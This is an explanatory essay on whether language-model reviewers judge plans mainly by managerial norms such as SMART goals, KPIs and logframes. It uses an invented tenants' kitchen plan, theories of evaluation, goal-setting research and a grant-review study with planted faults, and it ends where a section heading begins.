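# Do language models critique documents through a narrow set of managerial evaluation norms?

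## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. People increasingly use them to review documents, such as grant proposals, draft policies and scientific papers, as well as to write them. One worry is that the models' criticism comes from a single tradition of judging plans, that of management. On this view, a model would criticize almost any plan for lacking measurable targets, a budget, a timeline and performance indicators. It would overlook other grounds on which people judge plans, such as whether those affected agreed to the plan, whether it fits what they know about the place, and whether it is the right thing to do.

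An invented example shows what the worry predicts. A tenants' association wants to open a shared kitchen, and its plan fills one page. Members will cook in turn. A weekly meeting, open to every tenant, will decide what to buy and how to settle quarrels. Anyone in need gets a meal, and nobody has to prove the need. The secretary pastes the page into a chatbot and asks for a critique. The reply, also invented, runs:

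> The aim is commendable, but the plan lacks the detail needed for delivery. It has no budget, no indicators of success and no measurable targets, such as meals served per week. No named person owns the project, so accountability is unclear. The plan also has no risk register covering food safety, volunteer drop-out or rising costs.

Everything in that reply is true of the page, and some of it is useful, since people who feed strangers have to think about food safety and somebody must pay for the rice. But the tenants chose not to name an owner because the meeting makes the decisions. The reply also includes none of the questions a neighbour might have had about the same page, such as whether people who work evenings can attend, whether the older residents want a kitchen at all, or what happens to a member who never cooks.

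### Where the checklist comes from

The items in the invented review have a history in business planning and public administration. George Doran, a consultant who had directed corporate planning at a power company in Washington State, published the SMART acronym in November 1981, according to Haughey's *A Brief History of SMART Goals*. In Doran's original article, as quoted in RapidBI's *Why SMART Objectives don't work*, a good objective is specific (it picks out an area for improvement), measurable (it has a number, or at least an indicator of progress), assignable (it states who will do the work), realistic given the resources, and time-related. Most people now read the letters as specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, though the wording varies. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (Swann, Buchan and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 34 different terms for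 the letters in physical activity alone.

Under SMART, the tenants' "anyone in need gets a meal" might become "by 30 June, serve 60 meals a week at under £2 each, with the secretary responsible". But Doran wrote that the acronym "doesn't mean that every objective written will have all five criteria", and he warned that managers could lose the benefit of a more abstract objective in order to gain a number. A reviewer who faults the kitchen plan for not meeting one of the criteria applies a stricter rule than Doran proposed.

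A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a number used to track whether an organisation is meeting a goal. For example, a KPI might be meals served per week, with a target of 60. According to the UK government's *Guidance* (2025), the law generally requires a public body signing a contract worth more than £5 million to set at least three KPIs, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the ratings. The requirement doesn't apply if KPIs would be an inappropriate way to assess the supplier, for instance in a one-off delivery of goods.

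Aid agencies have a more elaborate tool, the logical framework or "logframe". In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired a consultancy to find out what was wrong with its project evaluations. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979) lists three problems that the consultants found: planning was vague, it was unclear what the project manager was responsible for, and evaluations caused arguments because, without agreed targets, evaluators relied on their own sense of what was good or bad. The consultants proposed a one-page table with four rows and four columns. The rows form a chain of hypotheses in which the inputs are expected to produce the outputs, the outputs to achieve the purpose, and the purpose to contribute to a wider goal. One column lists the assumptions each step makes about things outside the manager's control, and two others list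 the indicators of success and the means of checking them.

An indicator has to state quantity, quality and time. The manual builds one up for a rice project in Thailand, starting from "small farmers increase rice yields". It adds a quantity (30,000 farmers with about a hectare or less, yields up by 50 per cent), then a quality (no worse than the 1979 harvest), then dates (October 1979 to October 1981). The same procedure applied to the kitchen, with invented figures, gives this:

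| Level | Summary | Indicator | Means of checking | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer people on the estate go hungry | Households skipping meals fall from 15 to 10 per cent in two years | Yearly survey | The association keeps the room |
| Purpose | Anyone in need gets a meal | 60 meals a week by 30 June, all hot | Attendance sheet | Food prices stay stable |
| Outputs | A working kitchen and a rota | Open five evenings a week by 1 May | Rota | People in need feel able to come |
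| Inputs | Food, equipment, members' time | £6,000 a year | Receipts | Members turn up to cook |

The table would help the tenants in at least one way: it would prompt them to debate, before anyone buys a cooker, the assumption that people in need will feel able to come. But the weekly meeting does not fit naturally into it. At best the meeting counts as an input, a means of producing meals, although the tenants may see deciding together as half the point of the kitchen.

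USAID introduced the logframe in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971, and Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide. Many versions have followed, with different names for the levels, but INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2024), a guide for people who monitor and evaluate aid projects, finds a similar if-then logic in all of them.

"Managerial norms" here means the standards these tools share for judging a plan: measurable targets, budgets, timelines, named owners, risk registers and performance indicators. Governments took up many of the same standards from the late 1970s under the label "new public management". Hood (1991), a professor of public administration, listed seven doctrines of that movement, including control by named persons, explicit goals with indicators "preferably expressed in quantitative terms", and thrift. Hood traced them to a branch of economics concerned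 with incentives and a line of business management going back to the scientific management movement. Advocates presented the doctrines as neutral and adaptable to any political aim. Critics replied that different values call for different kinds of organisation. Readers' positions on this dispute will affect whether they see the invented kitchen review as plain competence or as an expression of one contestable idea of good organisation.

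### How a model reviews a plan

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. At first it mainly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a later stage of training, adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly or that do well against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with scores. The model then follows instructions and answers questions. An AI reviewer is a language model, used alone or as part of a larger system, that is asked to criticise or score a document. In the simplest case, the user supplies an instruction and the document, and the model returns a list of comments.

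*Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, a draft chapter from a handbook for software engineers, describes a case of this kind. An engineer asked a 2025 model, such as OpenAI's o3, to look for reasoning errors and unsubstantiated claims in an engineering strategy. The model reported both, and also listed missing elements, which the engineer had not asked for. One was a plan for testing the strategy, which the engineer thought was probably the most important gap. The feedback was far too long, so the engineer cut it to three points: find a measure of whether a new review group was becoming a bottleneck, run a four-week pilot, and delete the arbitrary success metrics. The model then rewrote the feedback around those points. A colleague who saw only the final version could not tell how much of its managerial content came from the model and how much from the engineer, who had asked for one new metric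 and removed several others.

The unrequested list of missing elements matters because a reviewer can notice an omission only with some prior idea of what a plan should contain. *MA-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark that uses a rubric to grade operational planning by twenty models, starts from the observation that a plan can be fluent and coherent and still omit a critical decision. No reference answer would expose that fault, because it is an omission. When the prompt names no standards, the model applies its default criteria, and the worry is about what those are.

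### Five claims in one

The worry bundles together five claims, and each could be true or false separately:

1. Models apply managerial criteria by default.
2. The range of criteria in their reviews is narrower than the range in reviews by people.
3. Different models converge on the same points.
4. Standards other than the managerial ones get too little weight.
5. Routine use of AI reviewers narrows the judgement of institutions.

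Testing the claim about defaults requires a neutral prompt, but many prompts already tell the model what standards to apply. The rubric for plans in *HoWToBench (2026)*, a benchmark of model writing, covers measurable objectives, timelines, responsibilities, contingency plans and "well-defined, quantifiable indicators" such as sales growth. A model that marks down the kitchen plan under that rubric is following its instructions. Many everyday requests also set the standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for managers* (2026) recommends ChatGPT for setting goals, building KPI dashboards and tracking owners and deadlines, and a manager who requests a KPI dashboard has already chosen the standard.

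Even if a model uses managerial norms by default, it may be able to apply others. The policy scholar Carol Bacchi developed WPR, a method for examining how a policy represents the problem it is meant to solve. In *reflexive ai the politics of prompting*, Bacchi (2026) reports that ChatGPT did "a superlative job" of applying WPR to a Chinese language policy. This is one person's judgment of one analysis, though it comes from the method's creator. It is good evidence that a model can apply a critical standard on request, but it doesn't show which standard the model would have applied without that request.

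The claim about range could be false even if the claim about defaults is true. Suppose every AI review of the kitchen plan mentions the budget but also raises 20 other matters, from fire exits to the feelings of the older residents, while each human reviewer raises three. The models would be managerial by default but still raise a wider range of matters than any single person. The comparison might reverse for groups, since ten people with three points each could cover 30 different matters, while ten runs of one model might return much the same 21. A fair test should therefore compare single AI reviews with single human reviews, and pools of AI reviews with human pools of the same size.

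Agreement between models is also a separate issue, since all models might agree on something unrelated to management, such as asking for clearer prose. Agreement is a worry when it concerns points on which informed people differ, but not when it concerns something every competent reviewer should notice, such as a kitchen with no fire exit.

Counting comments can show how often a standard comes up, but not whether the model gives it too little weight. For example, a review of a plan for a kitchen that tenants run for one another might mention the tenants' consent in its last line but base its whole verdict on the missing budget. Judging whether consent got too little weight also requires a view of how much it should count, which is a question of values that measuring the model cannot answer.

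The claim about institutions depends at least as much on how people use models as on the models themselves. A grants panel could read an AI review and overrule it. But applicants could also rewrite their plans to satisfy a model, which would remove variety before any panel sees them. If thousands of committees that used to differ all consult the same model, institutions could narrow even when that model is no narrower than a typical human reviewer.

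### Narrow compared with whom?

A review can be narrow only in comparison with other reviews, so the answer depends on whose reviews we choose. As an invented example, say we had 100 AI reviews of the kitchen plan, 100 by programme officers (the staff who assess applications for a funder) and 100 by tenants of other estates. If 95 of the AI reviews, 93 of the officers' and 30 of the tenants' mentioned the missing budget, the AI reviews would seem overly focused on money compared with the tenants' reviews but ordinary compared with the officers'.

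Programme officers often work from managerial templates. New Mexico's finance department (DFA) uses the *Grant Review Checklist MASTER* (2025) for grant applications, with lines for SMART goals, the management plan, monitoring, evaluation and indirect costs. Applicants for one US federal funding programme get a similar list, the *Cloud Global NOFO Applicant Checklist*, which includes a risk analysis, a logic model (a diagram linking activities to results), a monitoring plan and a detailed budget. A person who followed either list conscientiously would write something very close to the invented review.

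Official practice is broader than these checklists in some places. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for appraising public spending, states that objectives "must be" SMART, and charities bidding for central government money may have to follow the same rules. But it also requires officials to weigh benefits they cannot express in money and how costs and benefits fall on different groups, and it rules out choosing projects on benefit-cost ratios alone. Much of this human standard is managerial, but an AI reviewer that asked only for targets and a budget would be narrower still.

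Charities have taken up strategic planning too, though unevenly. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Often a funder had required the plan as a condition of funding, and in other cases a consultant or board member had recommended it. The documents they called strategic plans differed remarkably, so even people under the same pressure did not all produce the same thing.

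A model trained on the writing of funders, officials and consultants may therefore be copying an existing habit. EAB, a consultancy that works with universities, likens the way a model writes plans to the work of a university planning committee, and says both produce unobjectionable phrases. It has no measurements to support the analogy. If the analogy also held for reviews, the claim about defaults could be true even if the claim about range were false when models are compared with planning committees and programme officers.

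Language models that copy this habit could still expose new groups to it. More than half of the nonprofits in the Bay Area sample had no strategic plan. A tenants' association that has never applied for a grant has no programme officer to satisfy, and it might first encounter the funder's checklist when its secretary pastes a one-page plan into a chatbot.

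## What other ways of judging a plan are there, and when do measurable targets mislead?

If a reviewer says that the shared-kitchen plan needs a named owner, a tenant can reply that the members decide together. The two are judging the plan by different standards, and they won't settle the argument until they agree on which standard fits a kitchen. In *The Sociology of Critical Capacity* (1999), the sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot set out a theory of such arguments. They describe six "orders of worth", each a general idea of the common good that people use to rank persons and things in public. For example, a dinner host who decides whether to serve the grandmother or the boss first is choosing between rankings.

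Boltanski and Thévenot drew the orders from disputes they observed, classics of political philosophy and how-to guides for company employees. They paired Rousseau's *Social Contract* with two trade-union handbooks for the civic order, and Saint-Simon with a guide to productivity for the industrial order. The table below combines their summary with a teaching chart from Penn State (2015) that lists the test and the evidence for each order. The questions in the last column are invented.

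| Order | What gives worth | Typical test | Accepted evidence | A question about the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic | The collective interest | A vote, or a demonstration for a just cause | Laws and official rules | Can everyone whom the kitchen affects help to decide? |
| Market | Price | A deal | Money | Would people choose these meals over others at the same cost? |
| Industrial | Efficiency, productivity | A trial of whether it works | Measurements, statistics | How many meals does an hour of cooking yield? |
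| Domestic | Trust, reputation, tradition | Family ceremonies, and knowing whom to trust | The telling example | Who should hold the keys? |
| Inspired | Creativity, grace | The wandering of the mind, a stroke of genius | Intuition, emotion | Would anyone come for the love of it? |
| Fame | Recognition by others | The verdict of public opinion | Signs of public success | Do people on the estate know of it and speak well of it? |

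Managerial norms sit mostly in the industrial row. Boltanski and Thévenot list methods, criteria, plans, figures and graphs among the typical objects of the industrial world, and they describe good relationships there as organised, measurable and standardised. Targets, indicators, timelines and risk registers fit this description, as does the named owner, who is valued for doing a job competently. Budgets also involve money, which counts as evidence in the market order, and a reviewer who compares the price of a meal with what a caterer would charge is making a market argument. But a budget for a kitchen that sells nothing is mainly a planning tool. The two orders can also conflict. For example, a trader who drops a product as soon as demand shifts does well by market standards but badly by those of a five-year production plan.

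A few managerial norms also draw on other ways of judging. For example, a law that makes a public body publish its suppliers' KPI ratings uses industrial measures for a civic purpose, which is to let citizens check how officials spend public money. Boltanski and Thévenot call such mixtures compromises. Their example is workers' rights, which combine the rights of citizens with the worth of productive people.

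*Traduttore, traditore* (Grattarola, Gond and Haefliger, 2023), a review of more than 100 articles that use the theory, explains that all the orders are equally valid in principle and that people can criticise each from the standpoint of every other. Its example is a bank's strategic plan, which people could judge by competitiveness, efficient use of capital, the stability of the banking system, how fairly it protects jobs or the bank's reputation. The orders do not belong to fixed groups of people, so a programme officer can ask a civic question about the kitchen and a tenant can ask about the cost of rice. Boltanski and Thévenot imagine an aeronautical engineer who designs a laboratory test, discusses sales arguments, lunches with a senator, attends a union meeting and ends the day at a young pianist's concert, and who needs a different order at nearly every stop.

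The theory has limits as a guide for reviewers. Boltanski and Thévenot worked in France and treat their list of six orders as provisional, and later writers have added an ecological order and one built around networks and projects. More importantly, the theory describes how people justify their judgements but doesn't weight the orders against each other. Reviewers can use it to see that a review of the kitchen left out consent, but not to decide how much consent should count against cost.

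### The kitchen plan, reviewed three more times

A civic reviewer would start with the weekly meeting. The plan opens it to every tenant but sets no quorum, so four people could close the kitchen for everyone. A tenant who loses a dispute has no way to appeal. The plan also offers meals to anyone in need, so some diners may not be tenants and would have no vote on the rules that apply to them. This reviewer would side with the tenants on the missing owner.

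A domestic reviewer would want to know who already feeds people on the estate. Perhaps a woman on the third floor has cooked for two widowers for years, and the new rota would replace her with a stranger. The written plan omits who holds the keys, which neighbours won't sit at the same table, and how a proud man could accept a free dinner in front of people he has known for 30 years. This reviewer would count a story about the last thing the tenants tried to run together as evidence, and it might be more useful than a survey.

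The rota is the weak point from the inspired side, because members who cook only because it is their turn may do it dutifully and badly. A weekly vote on the shopping leaves little room for a member who finds a crate of ripe tomatoes on Thursday and has an idea for a meal. The page also gives no reason to come other than to eat.

The managerial review included none of these points, though several of the problems could make the kitchen fail sooner than a missing indicator would. The criticisms also conflict with one another. A domestic critic might find it cold to settle a quarrel between neighbours by a vote. A civic critic might object that the trusted woman with the keys has power without having been elected. Boltanski and Thévenot charted such criticisms between orders and found that civic attacks on hidden personal ties were extremely common in France. One example was the exposure of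 a mayor whose friend had won the contract for a playground.

Boltanski and Thévenot use a school exam to distinguish two ways of criticising from outside. A critic can accept the exam but object that the examiner gave credit for a pupil's accent and elegant jacket, in which case the remedy is a fairer exam. Or a teacher who hears the police beating students in the street can tell colleagues that solidarity matters more just now than carrying on with the exam. Similarly, a reviewer who asks the tenants for a quorum is improving their plan by a standard they already hold, while one who asks for 60 meals a week is proposing a different standard.

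A reviewer may judge the tenants' kitchen by its output even if the tenants never mentioned output. On this theory, as *Revisiting Critique* (Asdal and Doganova, 2025) explains, a critic steps outside a situation by bringing in an order that nobody there had yet invoked. But the reviewer should give the tenants a reason to judge a kitchen by its output, and saying that the plan "lacks detail" doesn't provide one.

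### When people disagree about the goal

A measurable target presupposes a goal, but people can agree on a plan without agreeing on what it is for. This point is central to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), an essay on how officials actually decide. It compares two methods. Officials who use the "root" method settle their values first, then look for the means that best achieve them, and judge a policy by whether it attains the stated objective. Officials who use the "branch" method compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and choose values and means together.

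If officials can't agree on objectives, the root method gives them no test of a good policy. Under the branch method, they can still test a policy by whether they agree on it. In Lindblom's example, liberals and conservatives in Congress continued to support extending old-age insurance for different reasons. Liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions. Labour mediators similarly reported that parties who could not agree on criteria could agree on specific proposals. Lindblom concluded that an administrator can reasonably defend a policy "without being able to specify what it is good for".

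The kitchen may be a case of this kind. One tenant might back it so that children don't go hungry, another to get to know the neighbours, and a third to stop the landlord from letting the room to somebody else. All three can vote to open it two evenings a week. If they had to fill in a logframe with one purpose and one indicator, they would have to choose one of these reasons, and the plan might lose two of its three supporters. ArtsJournal's *Strategic planning and muddling through* (2020) raises the same difficulty about a community orchestra. The orchestra's season could be either a means or an end, and whoever fills in its logic model has to choose one.

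Agreement is a weak test of a plan when some of the people it affects have no say. Three tenants can agree on a kitchen that keeps a fourth awake. *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary from the University of Utah, warns that officials who use Lindblom's method neglect important outcomes, alternatives and values. It recommends building measures of success and review dates into the programme, so even a follower of Lindblom may have good reason to ask for a number. In *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Bendor judges that Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959, because there is now better evidence on the limits of individual thinking and on conflicting preferences. But Lindblom's alternative has almost disappeared as a complete method of deciding, although its rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields, often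 alongside the optimising that Lindblom distrusted.

### Knowledge that does not fit on the form

Even when people agree on a goal, they may not be able to write down what they know about reaching it. In *Seeing Like a State*, a study of large state schemes that failed, Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill learned by dealing with a particular and changing setting. According to legend, Squanto, a Native American, told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear, a sign that tracks the local spring. A farmer's almanac might give 20 May instead. That date looks more exact, but it would need correcting for latitude, altitude and distance from the coast. A publisher afraid of blame for a ruined crop would also pick a late date, which wastes growing time.

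Scott argues more broadly that formal arrangements depend on informal ones that planners leave out. Trade unionists have long exploited this in work-to-rule strikes, in which employees slow production drastically by following every regulation exactly. During a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that these were slower than the methods they had worked out for themselves. Scott also describes two East German factories that met their quotas thanks to two people whose work did not appear on the organisation chart. One improvised repairs, and the other drove around the country trading soap powder, wine and cosmetics for spare parts. A reviewer who had only the chart might have recommended cutting both roles.

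Scott considers a single metric "an invaluable tool" for someone who understands the assumptions behind it and knows which questions it can't answer, but sees problems when the metric crowds out everything else. Scott also advises planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, expect surprises and assume that people who join later will improve the design.

Scott's argument may not fully apply to a grant form, because his worst cases, such as Soviet collectivisation, had an authoritarian state behind them, and a funder who wants a timeline has no such power. Scott also concedes that farmers who experiment without controls can draw false conclusions, and that the social orders planners set out to replace were often unjust. The economist Bradford DeLong, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), places Scott's book in the Austrian school's long campaign against central planning.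 But Scott argues that markets too rest on trust and cooperation that market exchange can't create, so the book doesn't clearly favour the market order over the industrial one.

### Goals mistaken for a strategy

Some sharp criticism of target-filled plans comes from inside management. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy*, the business scholar Richard Rumelt describes the strategic plan that the manufacturer International Harvester produced in July 1979. It had detail on every segment, a projected rise in farm-equipment market share from 16 to 20 per cent, and a graph of profits turning sharply upwards. A reviewer could have found most of the items on a managerial checklist in it. But the plan didn't mention the company's inefficient factories or its labour relations, which Rumelt calls the worst in American industry. A six-month strike followed, and the company soon began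 to collapse.

Rumelt sees a strategy as a way to overcome a difficulty, so readers can't judge a plan that doesn't name the difficulty. One chief executive offered a "20/20 plan" for revenue growth of 20 per cent a year and a profit margin of at least 20 per cent. These goals were specific, measurable and time-bound, but when Rumelt asked what would have to happen for the company to reach them, the executive talked about the will to win. A small city in the Pacific Northwest had 47 strategies and 178 action items, including one to create a strategic plan.

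Rumelt's alternative has three parts: a diagnosis of the challenge, a guiding policy for meeting it, and actions that support one another. In the 1990s, the chip designer Nvidia concluded that it was falling behind its competitors in performance. It based a numerical target on that diagnosis, releasing a new chip every 6 months instead of the usual 18, and set up three development teams on overlapping schedules.

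Applying this to the kitchen raises a question missing from all the reviews so far, which is why people on the estate go without meals. If they lack money, free food helps. If they have food but no working cooker, a kitchen with open hours might help more than a rota of cooks. If they are lonely and have stopped bothering to eat, eating with others matters more than what is served. Still, Rumelt's evidence is a set of cases picked with hindsight, so it can't show how many firms had a sound diagnosis and failed anyway.

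Adaptive approaches assume that nobody yet knows what is wrong or how to fix it. In *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) describe one such method for reforming governments in developing countries. Local people identify the problem, try several responses instead of carrying out a fixed design, and learn from quick feedback instead of an evaluation that arrives years later. A broad range of people takes part so that the reform is legitimate and workable as well as technically sound. The method is meant to avoid reforms in which governments "change what they look like, not what they do", as Andrews and colleagues wrote in the 2013 version.

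The American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton drew a similar conclusion about evaluation. A conventional evaluator helps to improve a programme and then judges whether it met its goals, which assumes that the programme will remain stable. In what Patton calls developmental evaluation, the evaluator joins the team of a programme that is still changing and provides data for the team's decisions. The goals may change along the way, and the measures with them.

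Both approaches need plenty of measurement, but they postpone committing to a particular number. Under either, the tenants might open on two evenings for six weeks, write down who comes and who stops coming, and let the meeting change the arrangement. A reviewer who wanted the outputs fixed in advance would mark that plan down, though it might be the more careful one. The weakness is that outsiders can find it hard to tell learning from drifting. If a group may revise its goals at any time, nobody can ever show that it missed them, so a funder has a fair reason to insist on some fixed points.

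### The case for targets

The experiments on goals are among the strongest evidence in favour of managerial norms. In 2002 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summed up 35 years of them in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*. In the basic experiment, researchers give some people a specific and difficult goal and tell others to do their best. Across several meta-analyses, the people with specific goals did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with a specific goal would beat roughly 66 to 79 per cent of the people told to do their best. The research covered more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. Locke and Latham's explanation is that people told to do their best can decide for themselves what counts as enough.

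A field study by Latham and James Baldes (1975) illustrates the effect. Drivers for a logging company were loading their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight, even though the company had already told them to do their best. It then set a goal of 94 per cent, and within months the loads settled at around 90 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have contributed, but the change was large and nobody had paid the drivers more for it.

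Studies of whole organisations support the same conclusion. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, including how they tracked performance and set targets. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know the firms' financial results. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable. But successful firms might be able to afford better management, so Bloom and other colleagues ran an experiment, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), with 17 textile firms in India. Every firm got a month of diagnosis from consultants. Firms chosen at random also got four months of help in adopting practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The sample was small,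 but the random assignment makes it unlikely that higher productivity led to the better practices.

Agreed indicators also let donors and taxpayers find out whether their money did anything, since donors can't attend every weekly meeting and taxpayers can't attend any. They protect recipients too. Tenants whom a funder judges by an agreed count are safer from an inspector who just dislikes them. Informal trust tends to favour groups that already know the right people, and a domestic standard would have let the mayor's friend keep the playground contract.

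This evidence deserves weight, but it applies less widely than it may seem to, because the loggers knew how to load a truck and the mills knew they wanted cloth with fewer faults. None of these studies tested whether a written plan works out better with indicators than without them.

### How targets go wrong

Goals work partly by directing attention toward some things and away from others. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, focuses on this effect. It cites an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990) in which students proofread a paragraph with errors of grammar and content. Students told to do their best corrected both kinds, while those told to correct the grammar tended to correct only the grammar.

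Ordóñez and colleagues also collect cases in which goals did harm. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. They also list excessive risk-taking and a loss of interest in the work for its own sake among the harms. Locke and Latham replied in the same year that their critics relied on anecdotes and blamed goal-setting for goals that managers had chosen badly. They have a point about frequency, since a collection of scandals doesn't show how many sales targets end in fraud. The proofreading result is harder to dismiss, because those students did nothing wrong and their goal was sensible but, like most goals, incomplete.

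The two camps disagree less about unfamiliar work. Locke and Latham's own summary reports that when people have yet to learn a complex task, a hard performance goal can produce worse results than "do your best", because people rush into methods instead of looking for a good one. They recommend a learning goal instead, such as finding a given number of ways to do the job. Tenants who have never run a kitchen, for example, might try three ways of sharing out the cooking before promising any number of meals.

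This finding matters for SMART, which people often defend by citing the goal-setting experiments. In a 2023 critical review, Christian Swann and colleagues, who study physical activity, argued that SMART isn't based on scientific theory and doesn't match the evidence. Locke and Latham found that difficult goals work best, while the A in SMART usually stands for achievable. SMART also doesn't distinguish performance goals from learning goals, which matters for inactive people who take up exercise because they are beginners. The review concerns exercise, and the harms it warns of are partly conjecture. But it undermines an inference that reviewers easily make, from strong evidence for specific, hard goals on familiar tasks to the claim that every objective in every plan should meet all five SMART criteria.

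Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the spread of auditing in Britain changed the organisations being audited. Auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, such as a lesson or a consultation, so they inspect the systems that an organisation uses to control and record it. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable. Sometimes they waste effort on paperwork that satisfies the auditor but doesn't change the work. In other cases, staff absorb the audit's standards and come to value the parts of their job that leave a record. Power relies on interpretation and examples, doesn't measure the effect, and doesn't settle how much worse things would be with no audit at all. But he does identify a harm that counting the targets met would never reveal.

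### When to ask for a number

It is reasonable to ask the tenants to log the fridge's temperature. Everyone on the estate wants food that doesn't make people ill, and the temperature closely tracks that risk. Whoever is cooking can act on the reading that evening, and writing it down doesn't itself affect the meals. Asking for receipts is nearly as easy to justify if the council pays for the rice.

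A target of sixty meals a week is a harder case. The tenants could reach it by handing out boxes at the door, which would end the shared meals, or by giving every shift to the two fastest cooks, which would end the turn-taking. Before asking for a target, a reviewer can therefore check whether the tenants could meet it in a way they would themselves call a failure. If they could, the figure may still be worth recording for discussion at the weekly meeting, but it shouldn't decide whether the kitchen has succeeded. A target set before the first meal is also a guess, though two months of attendance records could make it a reasonable commitment.

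Some requests for a measure change the plan before anyone tries to improve the number. Suppose a reviewer asks what share of the meals reach people in need. A member would have to question diners about their need, though the tenants' page promises that nobody will have to prove it. The kitchen would then have a means test, introduced as part of monitoring. A funder with a duty to taxpayers might accept other evidence, such as a visit, the minutes of the open meetings or a count of diners that involves no questions. If the funder can't pay without a figure for need, it should tell the tenants and let them decide whether the grant is worth the change.

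## What do language models criticise when they review plans and proposals?

The most detailed evidence comes from research grant applications. These are plans for work that hasn't started, but unlike the tenants' page, they follow a funder's headings, which already cover costs and the team's ability to deliver.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested AI reviewers on six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder in the UK. All six came from one university's computer science school. Researchers can rarely get many applications to study because applicants keep them private. The team damaged the six applications in 42 ways and checked whether an AI reviewer noticed. Because they had planted the faults themselves, they knew what the reviewer should find,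 which they wouldn't know in an ordinary review.

### Planted faults in grant proposals

The researchers compared three review systems. All of them used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, because the proposals had to stay on machines with no outside connection. The simplest gave the model the whole proposal at once, with the funding call and the official reviewing guidelines, and asked for a score from 1 to 6 with reasons. The second reviewed the proposal in four parts: vision and approach, team, resources, and ethics. The third, a "council of personas", had the model review the proposal in five roles.

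Three other models then compared each review with a description of the planted fault, and the majority verdict counted. A person also judged 50 of the cases, and two of the three models gave the same verdict as that person every time. To count as a full detection, a review had to criticise the fault or an obvious consequence of it. The percentages below are full-detection rates, calculated from the study's counts.

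| Group of faults | Example of a change | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Add a theme to the funding call that the proposal doesn't cover | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | Cut staff time from 40% of a post to 1% but keep the total cost | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | Squeeze the tasks into an unrealistic period | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency | Delete evidence that the team has a skill it needs | 7% | 11% | 7% |
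| Impact | Replace key stakeholders with irrelevant ones | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Clarity | Remove the explanations of acronyms | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All faults | | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The single-pass column seems to support the worry. The model caught 24 per cent of the funding and timeline faults together, but only 3 per cent of the faults in competency, impact and clarity. Budgets and timelines are managerial norms, and the model seems to have overlooked what good the research would do.

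The next column makes that reading doubtful. When the same model reviewed the same proposals in four parts, its detection of impact faults rose from 4 to 30 per cent, close to the rate for funding. Splitting a proposal is unlikely to make a model give impact more weight, so length is a likelier explanation for the missed faults. The single-pass prompts were often longer than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and Thorne and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned less well as texts grew longer. With shorter texts, the model caught 32 per cent of the funding and timeline faults and 17 per cent of the competency, impact and clarity faults, which reduced the gap between the two groups from sevenfold to about twofold.

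Some of the remaining difference may arise because some faults are much easier to see than others. If a project pays for 1 per cent of a researcher's time, the cost table contains an odd figure. If somebody deletes the sentence about a researcher's experience with a technique, the paragraph still reads well, and a reviewer can notice the loss only by working out that the project needs that technique. Nobody measured how often human reviewers would catch the same faults, so the low rate for competency could mean that the model neglects people's abilities or that the faults were hard for anyone to find.

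The alignment faults were caught at the highest rate, but they were also easier to catch. The researchers created them by editing the funding call and leaving the proposals unchanged. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the usual form of such calls from its training data, so it noticed departures from it. The mismatch may also have been obvious because the call contained a new requirement that nothing in the proposal met. Either way, a reviewer who catches such a fault is checking the proposal against the funder's instructions, which could concern anything from interdisciplinary work to budgets.

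The results for clarity faults are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that model reviewers are preoccupied with measurement. One change replaced figures with vague words, so that a survey of 1,250 people in 15 countries became a survey of many people in several countries. Such a reviewer should ask how many people and countries there were. The study seems to count this change as a clarity fault, and the single-pass reviewer fully identified only 6 of 674 clarity faults, so it can almost never have asked. It missed even random abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues think the model fills gaps from context instead of questioning them.

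A more basic problem with using detection rates to test the claim is that the judges ignored vague criticisms that would fit any proposal. This was sensible, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by complaining about everything, but the claim is about exactly these stock complaints. If a model told every applicant to add performance indicators, the habit would not have changed its score. The rates measure which kinds of damage the model can find, and it could be good at finding budget errors without raising budgets unduly often.

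### The council of five personas

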